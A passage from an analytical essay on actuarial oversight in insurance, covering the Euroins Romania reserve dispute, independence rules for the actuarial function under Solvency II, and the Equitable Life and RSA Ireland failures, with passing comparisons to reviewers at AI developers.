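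According to the Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities' *Euroins v EIOPA* (2023), the ASF asked EIOPA on 30 January 2023 for its view on how the company calculated its best estimate and on a complex quota share treaty that covered its motor liability business. Under a quota share treaty, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. The Bulgarian supervisor, worried about the ASF's actions, proposed a review by an independent audit and actuarial firm instead, but EIOPA decided to do its own assessment.

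On 17 March, without waiting for EIOPA's report, the ASF withdrew Euroins Romania's licence, declared the company insolvent and asked a court to open bankruptcy proceedings. EIOPA finished the report on 28 March.

Insurance Business' *EIOPA report puts Euroins shortfall at up to €581 million* reports the main result, a shortfall of €550 million to €581 million in the motor liability reserves in September 2022. Brussels Signal's *EU insurance regulation is not working, it needs an overhaul* (2024) describes the same amount as a deficiency in the net best estimate, which is the best estimate minus what the reinsurers would pay. The figure therefore depends on the reinsurance treaty as well as the claims.

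Some politicians and journalists have called this figure a capital shortfall, but a capital shortfall also depends on how much capital a company has and how much the law requires. The ASF did estimate a capital shortfall, of €400 million according to Romania Insider's *EBRD says no problem with Romanian subsidiary of Bulgarian insurer Euroins*. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that either is wrong.

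### The disputed reinsurance

When the ASF refused to recognise the existing quota share treaties, Euroins Romania signed a new contract with EIG Re, a reinsurer in its own group. Business Review put the risk transferred at 1.5 billion lei, or more than €300 million. Euroins said the new contract passed on 87% of the risk, up from 55% under the old treaties, and claimed a solvency ratio of 143%. Romania Insider's *Bulgaria's Eurohold seeks amicable agreement with Romanian market regulator* (2023) reported that the ASF also refused to endorse the new contract.

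Consider a hypothetical insurer that expects €500 million of claims. A reinsurance treaty that pays 55% of them leaves the insurer €225 million to pay itself, and one that pays 87% leaves it €65 million. If the supervisor refuses to recognise the treaty, the insurer must show that it can pay the full €500 million, even though its expected claims haven't changed.

The owners argued that the ASF had no right to ignore the contract. Eurohold (2023) called the withdrawal a hostile takeover and accused the ASF of failing to understand a reinsurance contract. Euroins relied on Article 32 of the Solvency II directive, which bars a supervisor from refusing a contract with a reinsurer authorised in the EU on grounds directly related to that reinsurer's financial soundness. The group also said the Bulgarian supervisor had confirmed EIG Re's solvency.

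Article 32 provides a serious argument against the ASF's objection if that objection was that EIG Re was too weak. But it leaves a supervisor free to ask whether a contract really transfers the risk. Arthur Cox's *EIOPA consults on supervisory expectations of reinsurance from third-country reinsurers* lists evidence that would help answer this, including side letters, termination rights and collateral. Those expectations concern reinsurers from outside the EU, so they would not have applied to EIG Re, but an actuary writing a reinsurance opinion would want to see the same evidence.

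An actuary would also have to consider that the insurer and its reinsurer had the same owner. Large insurance groups commonly reinsure their subsidiaries internally, which can work well when the group reinsurer has plenty of capital or passes the risk on. But until it passes the risk on, a bad year for Romanian motor claims hurts both companies. Insurance Business reported that Euroins planned to transfer the risk to international reinsurers within a month.

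### How far the shortfall can be trusted

EIOPA used data that Euroins Romania had reported to the ASF. According to a passage of the assessment quoted by Insurance Business, EIOPA did not use the ASF's inspection report and adjustments because it wanted to stay objective and impartial. It also did not ask the company for newer data. This limited both sides' influence on the assessment, but it meant that EIOPA had to rely on old figures from a company whose reporting the ASF had called incorrect. If the company had underreported its lawsuits, the true deficiency could have been larger than EIOPA calculated.

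Critics think the deficiency was much smaller. In the opinion article *When Brussels messes up*, Droese, a member of the European Parliament, argues that the ASF and EIOPA had confirmed the validity of the company's reinsurance contracts in 2021, and that the ASF changed its position without warning days before it acted. He estimates that this change undervalued the company's assets by €250 million to €300 million. Even subtracting €300 million from EIOPA's lower figure would leave a deficiency of €250 million.

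Droese also says that EIOPA overlooked tens of millions of euros that the company saved in late-payment penalties by cutting its average settlement time from 35 days to 7. He gives the penalty as 0.02% a day, or 73% a year, but 0.02% a day comes to 7.3% a year, and 73% would require 0.2% a day. The saving may still be real, but it would be too small to remove the remaining deficiency.

The EBRD's evidence is harder to reconcile with EIOPA's. The bank said that an independent actuarial expert had not confirmed the ASF's €400 million shortfall. Roos (2024), another member of the European Parliament, wrote in a question to the European Commission, *A full review of the EIOPA report on Euroins Romania*, that the actuarial report commissioned by the bank found the company solvent, with no capital gap. The EBRD was a shareholder in the parent company and stood to lose its investment, and the ASF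 had a decision to defend, but these interests do not show which estimate was right.

Actual claims would be a better test. Droese says payments since the collapse have been closer to the company's projections than to EIOPA's, but he gives no totals. Injury claims can also take many years to settle, so low payments in the first three years would not show which projections were right. EIOPA (2026) published its assessment on 20 March, almost three years after completing it, so other actuaries can now compare its estimates with the payments as they accumulate.

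### The litigation

Euroins first challenged EIOPA's report before the Board of Appeal, which hears appeals against the EU's financial supervisory authorities. The group complained that EIOPA had excluded it from the assessment and then let the ASF use the report in court. EIOPA replied that the report was a non-binding quantitative analysis and could not have influenced the withdrawal, which came before the report. In July 2023 the Board of Appeal dismissed the appeal as inadmissible because the report had no binding legal effects. It said Euroins could contest the findings in a national court if a national authority relied on them.

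The EU's courts did not examine the reserves either. The General Court (2024) dismissed a direct action against the report as inadmissible. In March 2025 the General Court (2025) rejected a challenge to EIOPA's refusal to investigate the ASF, holding that EIOPA is free to decide whether to investigate. MLex's *Insurer Euroins loses EU court fight over publication of license decision* (2025) reported that the group lost a case in December about the publication of a Board of Appeal decision.

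The company challenged the withdrawal of its licence before the Bucharest Court of Appeal on 11 April 2023. The General Court (2025) mentioned that challenge in its December judgment but gave no outcome. Separately, the Bucharest Tribunal opened bankruptcy proceedings in June 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected the company's appeal in a final decision, according to Ghetu (2025), in *EUROINS Romania's bankruptcy appeal rejected*.

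Romanian and Bulgarian courts now seem to disagree. Transnational Dispute Management's *EUROINS Insurance-Reinsurance SA v Phoenix Re AD* (2026) summarises a Bulgarian Supreme Court ruling of 20 April 2026 in one line, as a finding that the ASF revoked the licence unlawfully. In August, Curierul Național's *CITR obține două decizii importante în dosarul Euroins România* (2026) reported that a Bucharest court had refused to recognise an arbitration award made in Sofia. Euroins Romania's liquidator is still suing in Bucharest to annul the reinsurance contract.

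The owners have also brought a claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), alleging that Romania unlawfully expropriated their investment. Droese puts the damages they seek at more than €500 million. Romania replies that the investment treaty they rely on ended in 2022, before they filed the claim. In ICSID's *Decision on the Respondent's Rule 41 and Rule 48 Objections* (2025), the tribunal refused to dismiss the claim at the outset but left Romania free to pursue the objection. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) limits the next stage to that objection, so the tribunal will consider the dispute over the company's finances only if the owners defeat it.

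### The missing actuarial opinion

The Board of Appeal and the General Court describe the dispute without mentioning Euroins Romania's actuarial function. The function may have approved the reserves and the quota share treaty, or warned the company's board about both and been ignored. The case therefore offers no evidence about how well the function worked.

The Euroins Romania case shows why a reviewer needs to examine more than the technical provisions. By the time an insurer estimates what it owes, it has already sold the policies and signed the reinsurance contracts. The opinions on underwriting and reinsurance extend the review to those decisions, much as a reviewer at an AI developer might give an opinion on releasing a model as well as on its test scores. But Article 272 requires a report only once a year and does not say that the opinions must come before the decisions they concern.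 An insurer could renew its contracts in January and comply with an opinion written in March, when it would be too late for the board to change them until the following year.

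## How separate the actuarial function is from the work it checks

The actuarial function always has to judge a calculation that it coordinated, and it may have to check an estimate that its own members produced. An actuary who finds a serious fault in the method may therefore have the awkward task of telling the board that the function did part of its own job badly.

Several rules call for independence, each to guard against a different threat. Article 268 of the Delegated Regulation protects the function from pressure within the company. EIOPA's explanatory text to Guideline 46 separates calculation from validation, so that someone other than the person who produced an estimate tests its method, data and result. From 30 January 2027, an amendment to the directive will also separate the four key functions from one another. An insurer could comply with any one of these rules and still have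 an actuary who checks their own figures or reports to the manager whose figures they criticise.

### Who calculates and who validates

Under Guideline 46, an insurer that gives the actuarial function extra tasks should take appropriate measures against conflicts of interest. EIOPA gives more detail in the explanatory text, where it points out that coordinating the calculation does not explicitly include doing it, and leaves each insurer to decide who does. The insurer must divide responsibilities clearly enough for the calculation to get independent scrutiny. If the actuarial function both calculates and validates, the insurer needs procedures to avoid conflicts of interest, and the degree of separation should be proportionate to the risks in the calculation.

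The next paragraph of the text seems stricter, since it requires the insurer to "ensure and demonstrate" that calculation and validation "are independently performed". The two paragraphs are probably compatible if one function may do both jobs but no one may check their own work. EIOPA does not say what would count as a demonstration. A supervisor might ask for the validators' own calculations, or for a list of figures that changed because of them. An empty list would mean either that the calculations are very good or that the validation is weak.

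The explanatory text also has less force than the guideline. National supervisors don't have to declare whether they comply with it. When some respondents to the consultation asked EIOPA to describe it as purely illustrative, EIOPA refused and said it saw no problem if supervisors followed the text in their daily work. A supervisor can therefore use it to press an insurer, but the insurer could still dispute that it creates a legal duty.

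### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, half of them in a data file that the calculating team prepared. A careful validator working from the original claims records would find 80 of the errors. A validator who starts from the team's file will miss all 50 errors in it, and will find only 40 if they catch 80% of the rest. This validator's check helps much less than the insurer might think, because it relies on the same file as the calculation.

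A large insurer can avoid some of this by having one team of actuaries calculate the technical provisions and the actuarial function validate them. The validators then have no estimate to defend, but they know the claims less well. They may have to ask the calculating team why it chose a third-year factor of 1.25 rather than 1.35, and the people answering will want to keep 1.25. Both teams may also report to the same finance director, who could settle a disagreement between them before the board hears of it.

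It is cheaper to have separate people in one team do the work and check it. Two actuaries might estimate motor claims while two others estimate household claims, and each pair then checks the other's work. They know the business and can work quickly. But they probably use the same methods and spreadsheets, so they are likely to miss the same errors. They also have a reason to go easy on each other, since anyone who criticises a colleague's estimate may later have to defend their own. Their manager is responsible for both the estimate and the check, and would have to explain any disagreement between the two to the board.

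An insurer can also pay a consulting firm to validate the figures. Consultants may have seen similar claims at other companies, which helps when the insurer has only three years of data. The insurer's managers don't decide whether the consultants get promoted, but they do decide whether to hire the firm again. Consultants have limited time and may see only the files the insurer thinks to send.

An insurer that outsources its actuarial function to consultants still needs someone who can judge their work. EIOPA expects someone inside the company to oversee any key function that is fully outsourced, but that person does not need the same qualifications as the people doing the work. An overseer without actuarial training may not be able to tell a thorough report from a superficial one.

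Separate teams are probably the strongest of these arrangements if the validators report directly to the board. Good access to records and staff can make up for much of what the validators don't know about the claims, but it would not make a consultant less dependent on fees. A small insurer may be unable to afford two teams, though. If another actuary costs €150,000 a year, the motor insurer with €10 million of premiums and an expected surplus of €0.6 million would spend a quarter of that surplus. For an insurer with €200 million of premiums, the same cost is less than 0.1% of premiums.

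### Pressure from inside the company

Separating the validators from the calculation does little good if a manager can dictate their conclusions. EIOPA's *Specific provisions* reproduces Article 268, which requires insurers to organise all four key functions so that each is free from influences that could compromise its objectivity, fairness or independence. Each function reports to the board, which is ultimately responsible for it.

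Actuarial function staff may contact any member of staff on their own initiative. They must have the authority, resources and expertise they need, and unrestricted access to all relevant information. An actuary who suspects that injury claims are replacing repair claims can therefore ask the claims department without going through whoever produced the estimate. The function must also report any major problem in its area to the board promptly, so a serious error should not wait for the annual report.

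These are substantial rights, but Article 268 gives the actuary nobody to report to except the board, even if the directors themselves want a low estimate. It also does not protect the actuary from dismissal or specify who sets their pay and budget. A board could comply with the right of access and still give the function too few staff to use it, although a supervisor could object that the resources were inadequate.

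Two changes due in January 2027 affect the actuary's job and pay. Article 42 of the directive, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), will require an insurer that replaces the person responsible for a key function to give the supervisor its reasons. A board that wants to remove an actuary it finds difficult will therefore have to explain the decision in writing. The explanation may well be bland, but the supervisor can then ask the actuary for their own account.

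The change to pay could weaken the actuary's independence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) states that total variable pay should generally shrink considerably when the insurer's financial performance is poor. A higher estimate of claims reduces profits, so an actuary who insists on one could lose part of a bonus for doing the job properly, even if the bonus did not depend on the results of the department under review. The rule makes more sense for an executive whose decisions caused the losses. The same rules allow the insurer to reduce or reclaim bonuses from staff who took part in conduct that caused significant losses, which gives the actuary some reason not to approve a figure they know to be too low.

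### What EIOPA found in its peer review

EIOPA's *Peer Review of Key Functions* covers how national supervisors applied these rules in 2016, the first year of Solvency II, and during the preparations for it. Every national supervisor in the European Economic Area completed a questionnaire, and the reviewers then visited 8 supervisors and held 30 conference calls. They looked mainly at "key function holders", the people responsible for the four functions.

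In almost all countries, some insurers had given one person more than one key function. The two most frequent combinations were risk management with the actuarial function and risk management with compliance. Small insurers combined functions most often, but some large ones did too, and EIOPA told supervisors to challenge such combinations more strongly at bigger and more complex companies.

Combining the actuarial and risk management functions can remove a check even when somebody else calculates the technical provisions. Some insurers work out how much capital they need with their own internal model instead of the standard formula. Under the explanatory text to EIOPA's guidelines, the risk management function is responsible for designing and validating this model. The actuarial function helps design it, may use its results, and may do part of the validation. A person who ran both functions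 would be responsible for testing a model they had helped build and then relied on.

The review also found key function holders who worked under another key function holder or under the head of an operational department. Supervisors in half of the countries had seen this in at least one insurer. EIOPA accepts the arrangement if the subordinate has a direct, "unfiltered" line to the board and the insurer deals with conflicts of interest, including those over pay. Without that line, a finance director might reduce an actuary's warning that claims could exceed the estimate by €20 million to "some uncertainty". EIOPA recommended that the supervisors of Belgium, Estonia, Greece, Norway and Slovakia guarantee key function holders' independence, including a direct line to the board.

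Other combinations were less common. In nearly all countries, some holders of the risk management, actuarial or compliance functions also did operational work, but generally only rarely or occasionally. Several supervisors could not fully describe their market, so the true number may have been higher. Most supervisors accepted a key function holder on the board only if the insurer's size and risks justified it. Supervisors that had concerns about an appointment usually discussed them with the insurer rather than issuing a formal decision.

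EIOPA (2018) made recommendations to 18 supervisors and, for the first time in a peer review, named them in the published findings. EIOPA's *Follow-up report to peer review* (2021) found that 12 had fully carried out the recommendations and six only in part. Most supervisors had begun to meet key function holders regularly, which gives an actuary a chance to raise a concern without first asking the board. But when a director also held a key function, supervisors tended to check only case by case, especially at high-risk insurers, whether the other directors challenged that person.

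This is good evidence that insurers combined and subordinated these roles, and that many supervisors later watched them more closely, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the checks. EIOPA was assessing supervisors, so it did not set out to compare the reserves of insurers that combined roles with those of insurers that separated them. The review's six topics also did not include the division between calculation and validation.

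### Different people from January 2027

The amended directive turns part of this supervisory expectation into a rule. Under the new Article 41(2a), member states must require insurers to appoint different people to carry out the risk management, actuarial, compliance and internal audit functions. Each function must also operate independently of the others, to avoid conflicts of interest.

There are two exceptions. An insurer classified as small and non-complex may let the person responsible for risk management, actuarial work or compliance take on another key function, do another job or sit on the board. Other insurers may do the same with their supervisor's advance approval. In either case, the insurer must manage potential conflicts of interest properly, and the combination must not compromise the person's ability to do the work. As written, these exceptions could allow one person to be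 both actuary and chief executive, as was once the case at Equitable Life in Britain.

A non-life insurer counts as small and non-complex only if it meets several conditions, including having annual premiums of no more than €100 million and holding the required capital. Insurers with an internal model cannot qualify, so they would need approval to combine the functions.

One of the conditions depends on the claims estimate that the actuarial function checks. A non-life insurer's claims and expenses, after reinsurance, must have averaged less than 100% of its premiums over the previous three years. An insurer that averages €80 million of premiums and €82 million of claims and expenses has a ratio of 102.5% and does not qualify. Cutting its average claims estimate by €3 million lowers the ratio to just under 99%, which meets the condition. An insurer that underestimates its claims is therefore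 more likely to qualify for weaker separation of the people who check the estimate.

An insurer that meets the conditions notifies its supervisor, who normally has two months to object. If the supervisor doesn't reply, the insurer gets the classification. The supervisor can object only if the insurer doesn't meet the conditions, has too little capital or has a market share above 5%, so it can't refuse just because it distrusts the insurer's governance. The supervisor can later ask the insurer in writing to stop combining functions if the insurer's system of governance isn't effective or if the supervisor has certain other serious concerns.

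For insurers that need approval, the European Commission has written an exhaustive set of conditions for each kind of exception, to limit the grounds for refusal. National supervisors will also have to publish more aggregate statistics, which may show how common the exceptions become. Insurers that used an equivalent exception by 28 January 2025 may keep it for up to four financial years without following the new procedures, so some of the combinations EIOPA found could continue after the law changes.

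*Article 271 Internal audit function*, as first adopted, allowed internal auditors to carry out other key functions under certain conditions. EIOPA found such combinations in 15 countries, though not often. An internal auditor who also ran the actuarial function would have to audit their own work. The Commission's amending regulation removes this permission. The law firm Ashurst expects the regulation to apply from 30 January 2027, the same date as the amended directive.

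Article 41(2a) is less clear about jobs outside the four key functions. Its first sentence does not expressly stop an actuary from also running the pricing department, but there would be little reason for the exceptions to mention "any other function" if every insurer could already allow this. Even when different people hold the key functions, one can still manage another. The actuary could report to the chief risk officer, for example, although a supervisor could argue that the actuarial function was then not independent of risk management.

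The new article separates the actuarial function from the other key functions, but it does not require different people within the actuarial function to do the calculation and the validation. An insurer could appoint a different person to each of the four functions and still have the same actuaries calculate the technical provisions and then validate them. A supervisor who thought the two jobs were too close would have to rely on other rules, such as the general wording of Article 268, EIOPA's explanatory text, or a national requirement like Ireland's for a second actuary.

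## Equitable Life: an appointed actuary who also ran the company

Roy Ranson became chief executive of Equitable Life in July 1991, when Britain had no express rule separating an insurer's actuary from its managers. He had been the company's appointed actuary, the person legally responsible for valuing what it owed, since 1982, and he held both posts until the end of July 1997. Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, owned by its policyholders. It closed to new business in December 2000 and cut the value of their policies in July 2001.

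Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, investigated the company for the government and published the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004). The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, then examined the regulators, and Sir Derek Morris reviewed the actuarial profession. The Ombudsman had no power to judge the company, and Penrose declined to say whether anyone had breached a duty. The inquiries emphasised different failures partly because their remits differed.

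### One actuary with two duties

A 1973 act introduced the appointed actuary system, and the Insurance Companies Act 1982 continued it. As HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009) explains, a life insurer's appointed actuary had to investigate its finances every year, value its liabilities and calculate how far its assets exceeded them. The actuary's report normally went to the board. The company also had to send an abstract of it to the regulator as part of its annual returns, which the public could read. By the late 1990s Equitable Life's returns ran to about 400 pages a year.

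The regulator was at first the Department of Trade and Industry, advised by the Government Actuary's Department. It followed the principle of "freedom with publicity", under which insurers could design and price their products as they liked if they published their finances. The regulator could also intervene to protect policyholders' reasonable expectations. These went beyond contractual rights, but the law never defined them. According to the government's statement on the Penrose report in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the system left the appointed actuary to monitor those expectations.

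The board and the regulator therefore both depended on the same person's work. The *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (Morris, 2005) notes that appointed actuaries certified their own calculations of liabilities. No rule required the company's auditors or a second actuary to check these calculations.

### The guaranteed annuity rates

Between 1956 and 1988 Equitable Life sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum annuity rate at no extra charge. An annuity is an income for life that a policyholder buys at retirement with their pension savings, and the annuity rate is the yearly income as a percentage of those savings. At a rate of 10%, £100,000 buys £10,000 a year.

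Policyholders' funds grew through regular bonuses and a final bonus. The company could not take back a regular bonus once it had added it, but the final bonus was not guaranteed until the policyholder claimed.

The guarantee cost nothing as long as the company's ordinary annuity rates were higher. But interest rates fell and people lived longer, so ordinary rates dropped below the guaranteed ones briefly in late 1993 and again from 1995. By September 1998 the rates guaranteed in policies sold between 1975 and 1988 were about 25% above the ordinary ones, according to *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, the opening chapter of the Penrose inquiry's report.

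Equitable Life dealt with this by reducing the final bonus of anyone who used the guarantee. In September 1998 Chris Headdon, by then the appointed actuary, gave the non-executive directors the example of a policyholder with £80,000 in guaranteed benefits, a final bonus of £20,000 and a guaranteed annuity rate of 10%. The last column below adds what the policyholder would get if the company applied the guaranteed rate to the whole fund.

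| Current annuity rate | Yearly income at the current rate | Yearly income Equitable Life would pay | Yearly income at the guaranteed rate with the full bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 7.5% | £7,500 | £8,000 | £10,000 |

When the current rate is 9%, the company halves the final bonus to £10,000. The remaining £90,000 buys £9,000 a year at the guaranteed rate of 10%, which is what the policyholder would have received without a guarantee. The guarantee is worth something only if the current rate falls below 8%, because the company must still pay 10% on the other £80,000 even if it removes the whole final bonus.

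Managers defended this as fair to other customers. At a current rate of 7.5%, an income of £10,000 a year costs about £133,000 to provide, but this policyholder has a fund of £100,000. In a mutual company, the remaining £33,000 has to come from the other policyholders, many of whom had no guarantee.

Headdon told the directors that paying the guaranteed rate on full funds could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He expected to reserve only about £100 million, mainly because he assumed that contract law allowed the company to go on cutting bonuses. A second actuary could have confirmed every calculation and still missed the danger by not asking what would happen if the company lost in court.

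### The House of Lords ruling

Equitable Life started a test case in January 1999 against Alan Hyman, a policyholder with guarantees. In September the High Court held that policyholders' expectations did not amount to a contractual right, according to the case summary *Equitable Life Assurance Society v Hyman*. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company in January 2000, as did the House of Lords on 20 July.

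The company's articles of association gave its directors discretion over bonuses. CMS's *House of Lords delivers Equitable Life judgement* explains that the Lords found an implied limit, which barred the directors from using this discretion to undermine the guarantees the company had sold. In the example, the policyholder would get £10,000 a year in every row of the table.

The company put itself up for sale to raise new capital, but found no buyer. Penrose thought a £1.5 billion bill should not, on the face of it, have ruined a company with £32 billion in funds. He traced its weakness to years of excessive bonuses. The Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body, says the company paid out nearly all its yearly earnings, unlike most British mutuals at the time, and recorded no liability for the guarantees until 1998.

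According to Hansard, Penrose calculated that departing policyholders had taken £1.8 billion more than their fair share by the end of 2000. The company's new managers disputed that this explained the cuts of July 2001. Penrose also criticised valuation methods that had made the company look stronger, including an adjustment the company used from 1992 to 2000 and never clearly explained to the Government Actuary's Department. He thought the regulations did not allow this adjustment.

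### What the board knew

Penrose found that Ranson had not told the board about management decisions between 1983 and 1993 to recover the cost of the guarantees from final bonuses. He also had not told it about the risks this created for policyholders without guarantees, or about the business risks involved in his general actuarial management. Until the autumn of 1997, the board had at best a limited understanding of the guarantees, and some directors may have had none.

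The directors formally approved the 1993 bonus declaration, which included the special calculation for people who used the guarantee. But the inquiry found no detailed paper explaining the calculation to them. Alan Tritton, who chaired the audit committee, said in October 1998 that the issue had taken the board by surprise.

Five years earlier, in November 1993, Andrew Soundy, a more junior actuary at the company, had warned Ranson in a memorandum that people might think the approach underhand. He proposed confining the extra cost to the classes of policy that carried guarantees. Headdon, then responsible for valuation, opposed the idea, and Soundy made no progress when he met Headdon and Ranson. Because Ranson was both chief actuary and chief executive, Soundy could appeal only to the board, which relied on Ranson for its actuarial advice.

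Penrose also found that the directors lacked the collective skills for the task and had no effective arrangement for anyone to examine actuarial reports in detail and report back. The non-executives depended so completely on Ranson that they had little influence over the company's actuarial management. Separating his two jobs might have given them a chief executive willing to question the actuary, but they would still have lacked the skill to do so themselves.

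The dates also suggest that the combined role was not the main cause. The undisclosed decisions began in 1983, eight years before Ranson became chief executive, and the company kept its bonus policy after he left. Different people held the two roles in 1998, when Alan Nash was chief executive and Headdon was the appointed actuary, yet Headdon made clear that actuarial staff should support the policy without question.

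The board learned much more once the policy became a public controversy. Headdon gave it the £1.5 billion figure in September 1998, and the company's solicitor warned that policyholders might argue they had been led to expect the same bonus either way. Penrose found no record of how the directors responded to the warning.

### How far the regulator relied on the actuary

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) made the most direct criticism of the combined role. Ann Abraham, the Ombudsman, described the appointed actuary as a central "whistle-blower" in the system. She concluded that by letting Ranson hold both jobs, the regulators had made themselves unable to rely on him in that role. An appointed actuary was supposed to warn the regulator if he thought managers were declaring bonuses the company couldn't afford, but because Ranson also ran the company,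 he would have had to report himself.

This was one of her ten findings of maladministration. She could not establish, however, that the combined role had itself caused injustice to policyholders.

The government rejected the finding. HM Treasury argued that the regulator had no legal ground to block Ranson's appointment as chief executive or to remove him later. In 1989 Parliament had barred a company's officers and employees from auditing it, but had introduced no such bar for actuaries. The regulator had pressed Equitable Life to separate the posts because it feared that one person would have too much control. The company refused, and the regulator could not legally compel it.

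Abraham also thought the regulators could have examined the company more closely while one person held both posts. The Treasury replied that Equitable Life could have challenged closer scrutiny in court if the combined role was the only reason for it. Abraham pointed out in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Injustice unremedied* (2009) that Penrose had shared her concern. He thought the joint posts gave the regulators a greater responsibility to check the actuary's assumptions independently.

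Her argument about scrutiny seems stronger than her argument about removing Ranson. The regulators already received the company's returns, and the Treasury accepted that government actuaries had left questions about interest rates and the affordability of bonuses unresolved. They could have pursued those questions whoever held the two jobs.

Penrose and Abraham disagreed about why regulation had failed. Penrose blamed a light-touch system that ministers had chosen and had not updated as final bonuses became more important, but he considered regulatory failings secondary and the company principally responsible for its misfortunes. Abraham thought Parliament had given the regulators wide powers, which they had failed to use. Penrose also said the company had not properly disclosed its guarantees. Abraham said its earlier returns had disclosed them fully and the regulators had failed to consider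 the implications.

The economist John Kay was less critical of the regulators, writing in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis* (2008) that in many respects they emerged with credit. He argued that the company had enough assets to meet its narrowly defined liabilities but not its customers' expectations. The Ombudsman, however, found that the company had not always met even the regulatory test of solvency.

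In 1998 the regulators became tougher about the guarantees and told the company to reserve in full for its older retirement annuity contracts. Equitable Life used reinsurance to reduce the effect. Headdon wrote a side letter stating that the reinsurance contract would be cancelled, not renegotiated, if claims exceeded £100 million. The company nevertheless took credit in its returns for £809 million of reinsurance in 1998, £1,098 million in 1999 and £808 million in 2000.

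Penrose said the regulator would not have accepted so much credit if it had known about the letter, but he declined to comment on the intention behind it. The Ombudsman found that the reinsurance had no economic substance and that the regulators should not have allowed the credit. By this time the actuary and the chief executive were different people, so separating the two jobs had not been enough to protect the accounts.

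### The profession's standards

Penrose found that actuaries' professional guidance set no standards of performance and left too much to the individual appointed actuary. The guidance did not tell appointed actuaries how to interpret policyholders' reasonable expectations, although the regulatory system relied on them to do so. Morris adds that the profession investigated misconduct only after a complaint, even though few customers could recognise poor actuarial advice and its effects might take years to appear. One conduct standard had prevented actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries.

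Penrose also thought that actuaries sometimes went beyond their expertise by making decisions that depended on the law. The £100 million reserve at Equitable Life depended on such a decision, although the company did take legal advice in 1998. An AI developer's reviewers could also be tempted to decide questions outside their field, and they have no established profession to set limits.

Morris's review described an "understanding gap" between actuaries and the people who used their advice. Many users admitted that they trusted their actuary without scrutinising the advice or having anyone else review it. Morris still saw no reason to doubt that the overwhelming majority of actuaries were skilled and committed.

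### The actuaries' defence

In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, Headdon blamed the crisis on the House of Lords judges, who he said had found a guarantee in the policies that nobody had previously thought was there. He also accused Penrose of failing to take a balanced view of the evidence.

The legal part of this defence has some support. Two senior barristers backed the company's approach in 1998, and the High Court did not think that policyholders' expectations amounted to a contractual right. But Penrose noted that the company's instructions to one of the barristers left out several of its solicitors' reservations. By November 1998 the legal advice was that the company could lose. That uncertainty was a reason to hold more capital, and it does not explain the excessive bonuses of earlier years.

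Collins, Dewing and Russell argue in *Between Maxwell and Micawber* that Penrose's report presents itself as a factual account but depends on choices about plot and character. Their criticism is a reason for caution about the report's portrait of Ranson. It matters less for the reserve figures and the side letter, which do not depend on how the report portrays anyone.

The regulator decided not to investigate Ranson. According to Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action*, the regulator thought an investigation would be a poor use of resources because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City again.

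The profession said it had already begun to change. The Actuarial Profession (2004) listed five initiatives that predated the Morris review, including a proposal for a standards board with a majority of independent members. Michael Pomeroy, president of the Institute of Actuaries, said in The Independent's *Actuaries blasted after pensions crisis* that many of the events dated from the late 1980s and that it was now a different profession.

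### Losses and compensation

Out-Law News reported estimates that more than a million policyholders may have lost over £4 billion. The Equitable Members Action Group's *Further Memorandum to the Public Administration Select Committee* put the losses at about £4.8 billion. The group represented policyholders seeking compensation, so it had an interest in a high figure.

The Ombudsman recommended compensating people for the losses maladministration had caused them, compared with investing elsewhere, but not for general falls in the stock market. In January 2009 the government apologised and promised payments only to those who had suffered disproportionately. After a change of government, the Treasury set aside about £1.5 billion for payments in its October 2010 spending review, roughly a third of the estimated losses.

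### From the appointed actuary to today's rule

Britain began to dismantle the appointed actuary system before Morris finished his review. The Financial Services Authority, the regulator since the late 1990s, moved decisions about investments and bonuses from the actuary to the board. In December 2004 it replaced the post of appointed actuary in life insurance with a new actuarial function. It also required auditors of life insurers to take advice from a "reviewing actuary", so that a second actuary would examine the liabilities.

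Morris supported that check. He also thought self-regulation by actuaries had failed to protect the public, but that a dedicated statutory regulator would cost too much for a profession with only 4,500 fully qualified practising members. He therefore recommended that the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants, also oversee actuaries and set up a separate board to write their technical standards.

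He also wanted active monitoring of whether actuaries followed those standards, and clearer legal protection for those who reported problems to a regulator. To narrow the understanding gap, he proposed a standard on how actuaries should communicate their advice, and training to help insurers' non-executive directors challenge it. The Professional Oversight Board took over supervision of the profession in April 2006, according to its report *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006). The Financial Reporting Council also created a Board for Actuarial Standards.

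Today's rule on the actuarial function comes from Solvency II. In June 2024, the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's insurance supervisor, required insurers to have an "effective actuarial function" with the same duties as those in Article 48 of the EU directive. The people who carry it out must have suitable mathematical knowledge and relevant experience, but the rule does not expressly require them to be qualified actuaries.

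The rule covers several of the gaps at Equitable Life. The function must tell the board how reliable and adequate the technical provisions are, and its opinion on reinsurance would be an obvious place to raise a side letter like Headdon's. But the rule does not itself specify whether the head of the function may also be chief executive, and the EU's new requirement that different people hold the key functions does not apply to insurers in Britain.

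## Ireland: manipulated claims data, signed opinions and a second actuary

Ireland already required a signed actuarial opinion when managers at RSA Insurance Ireland began to manipulate its claims data in 2009. Every year, a named actuary had to certify to the supervisor, the Central Bank of Ireland, that a non-life insurer's reserves were adequate. RSA's actuary signed for each year from 2009 to 2012, although he knew that the company's database understated some of its largest claims. An outside actuary could have found the main weakness at Equitable Life by questioning the assumptions, but a second actuary at RSA could have agreed with every assumption and still misjudged the reserves because the data were false.

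### Seventeen claims

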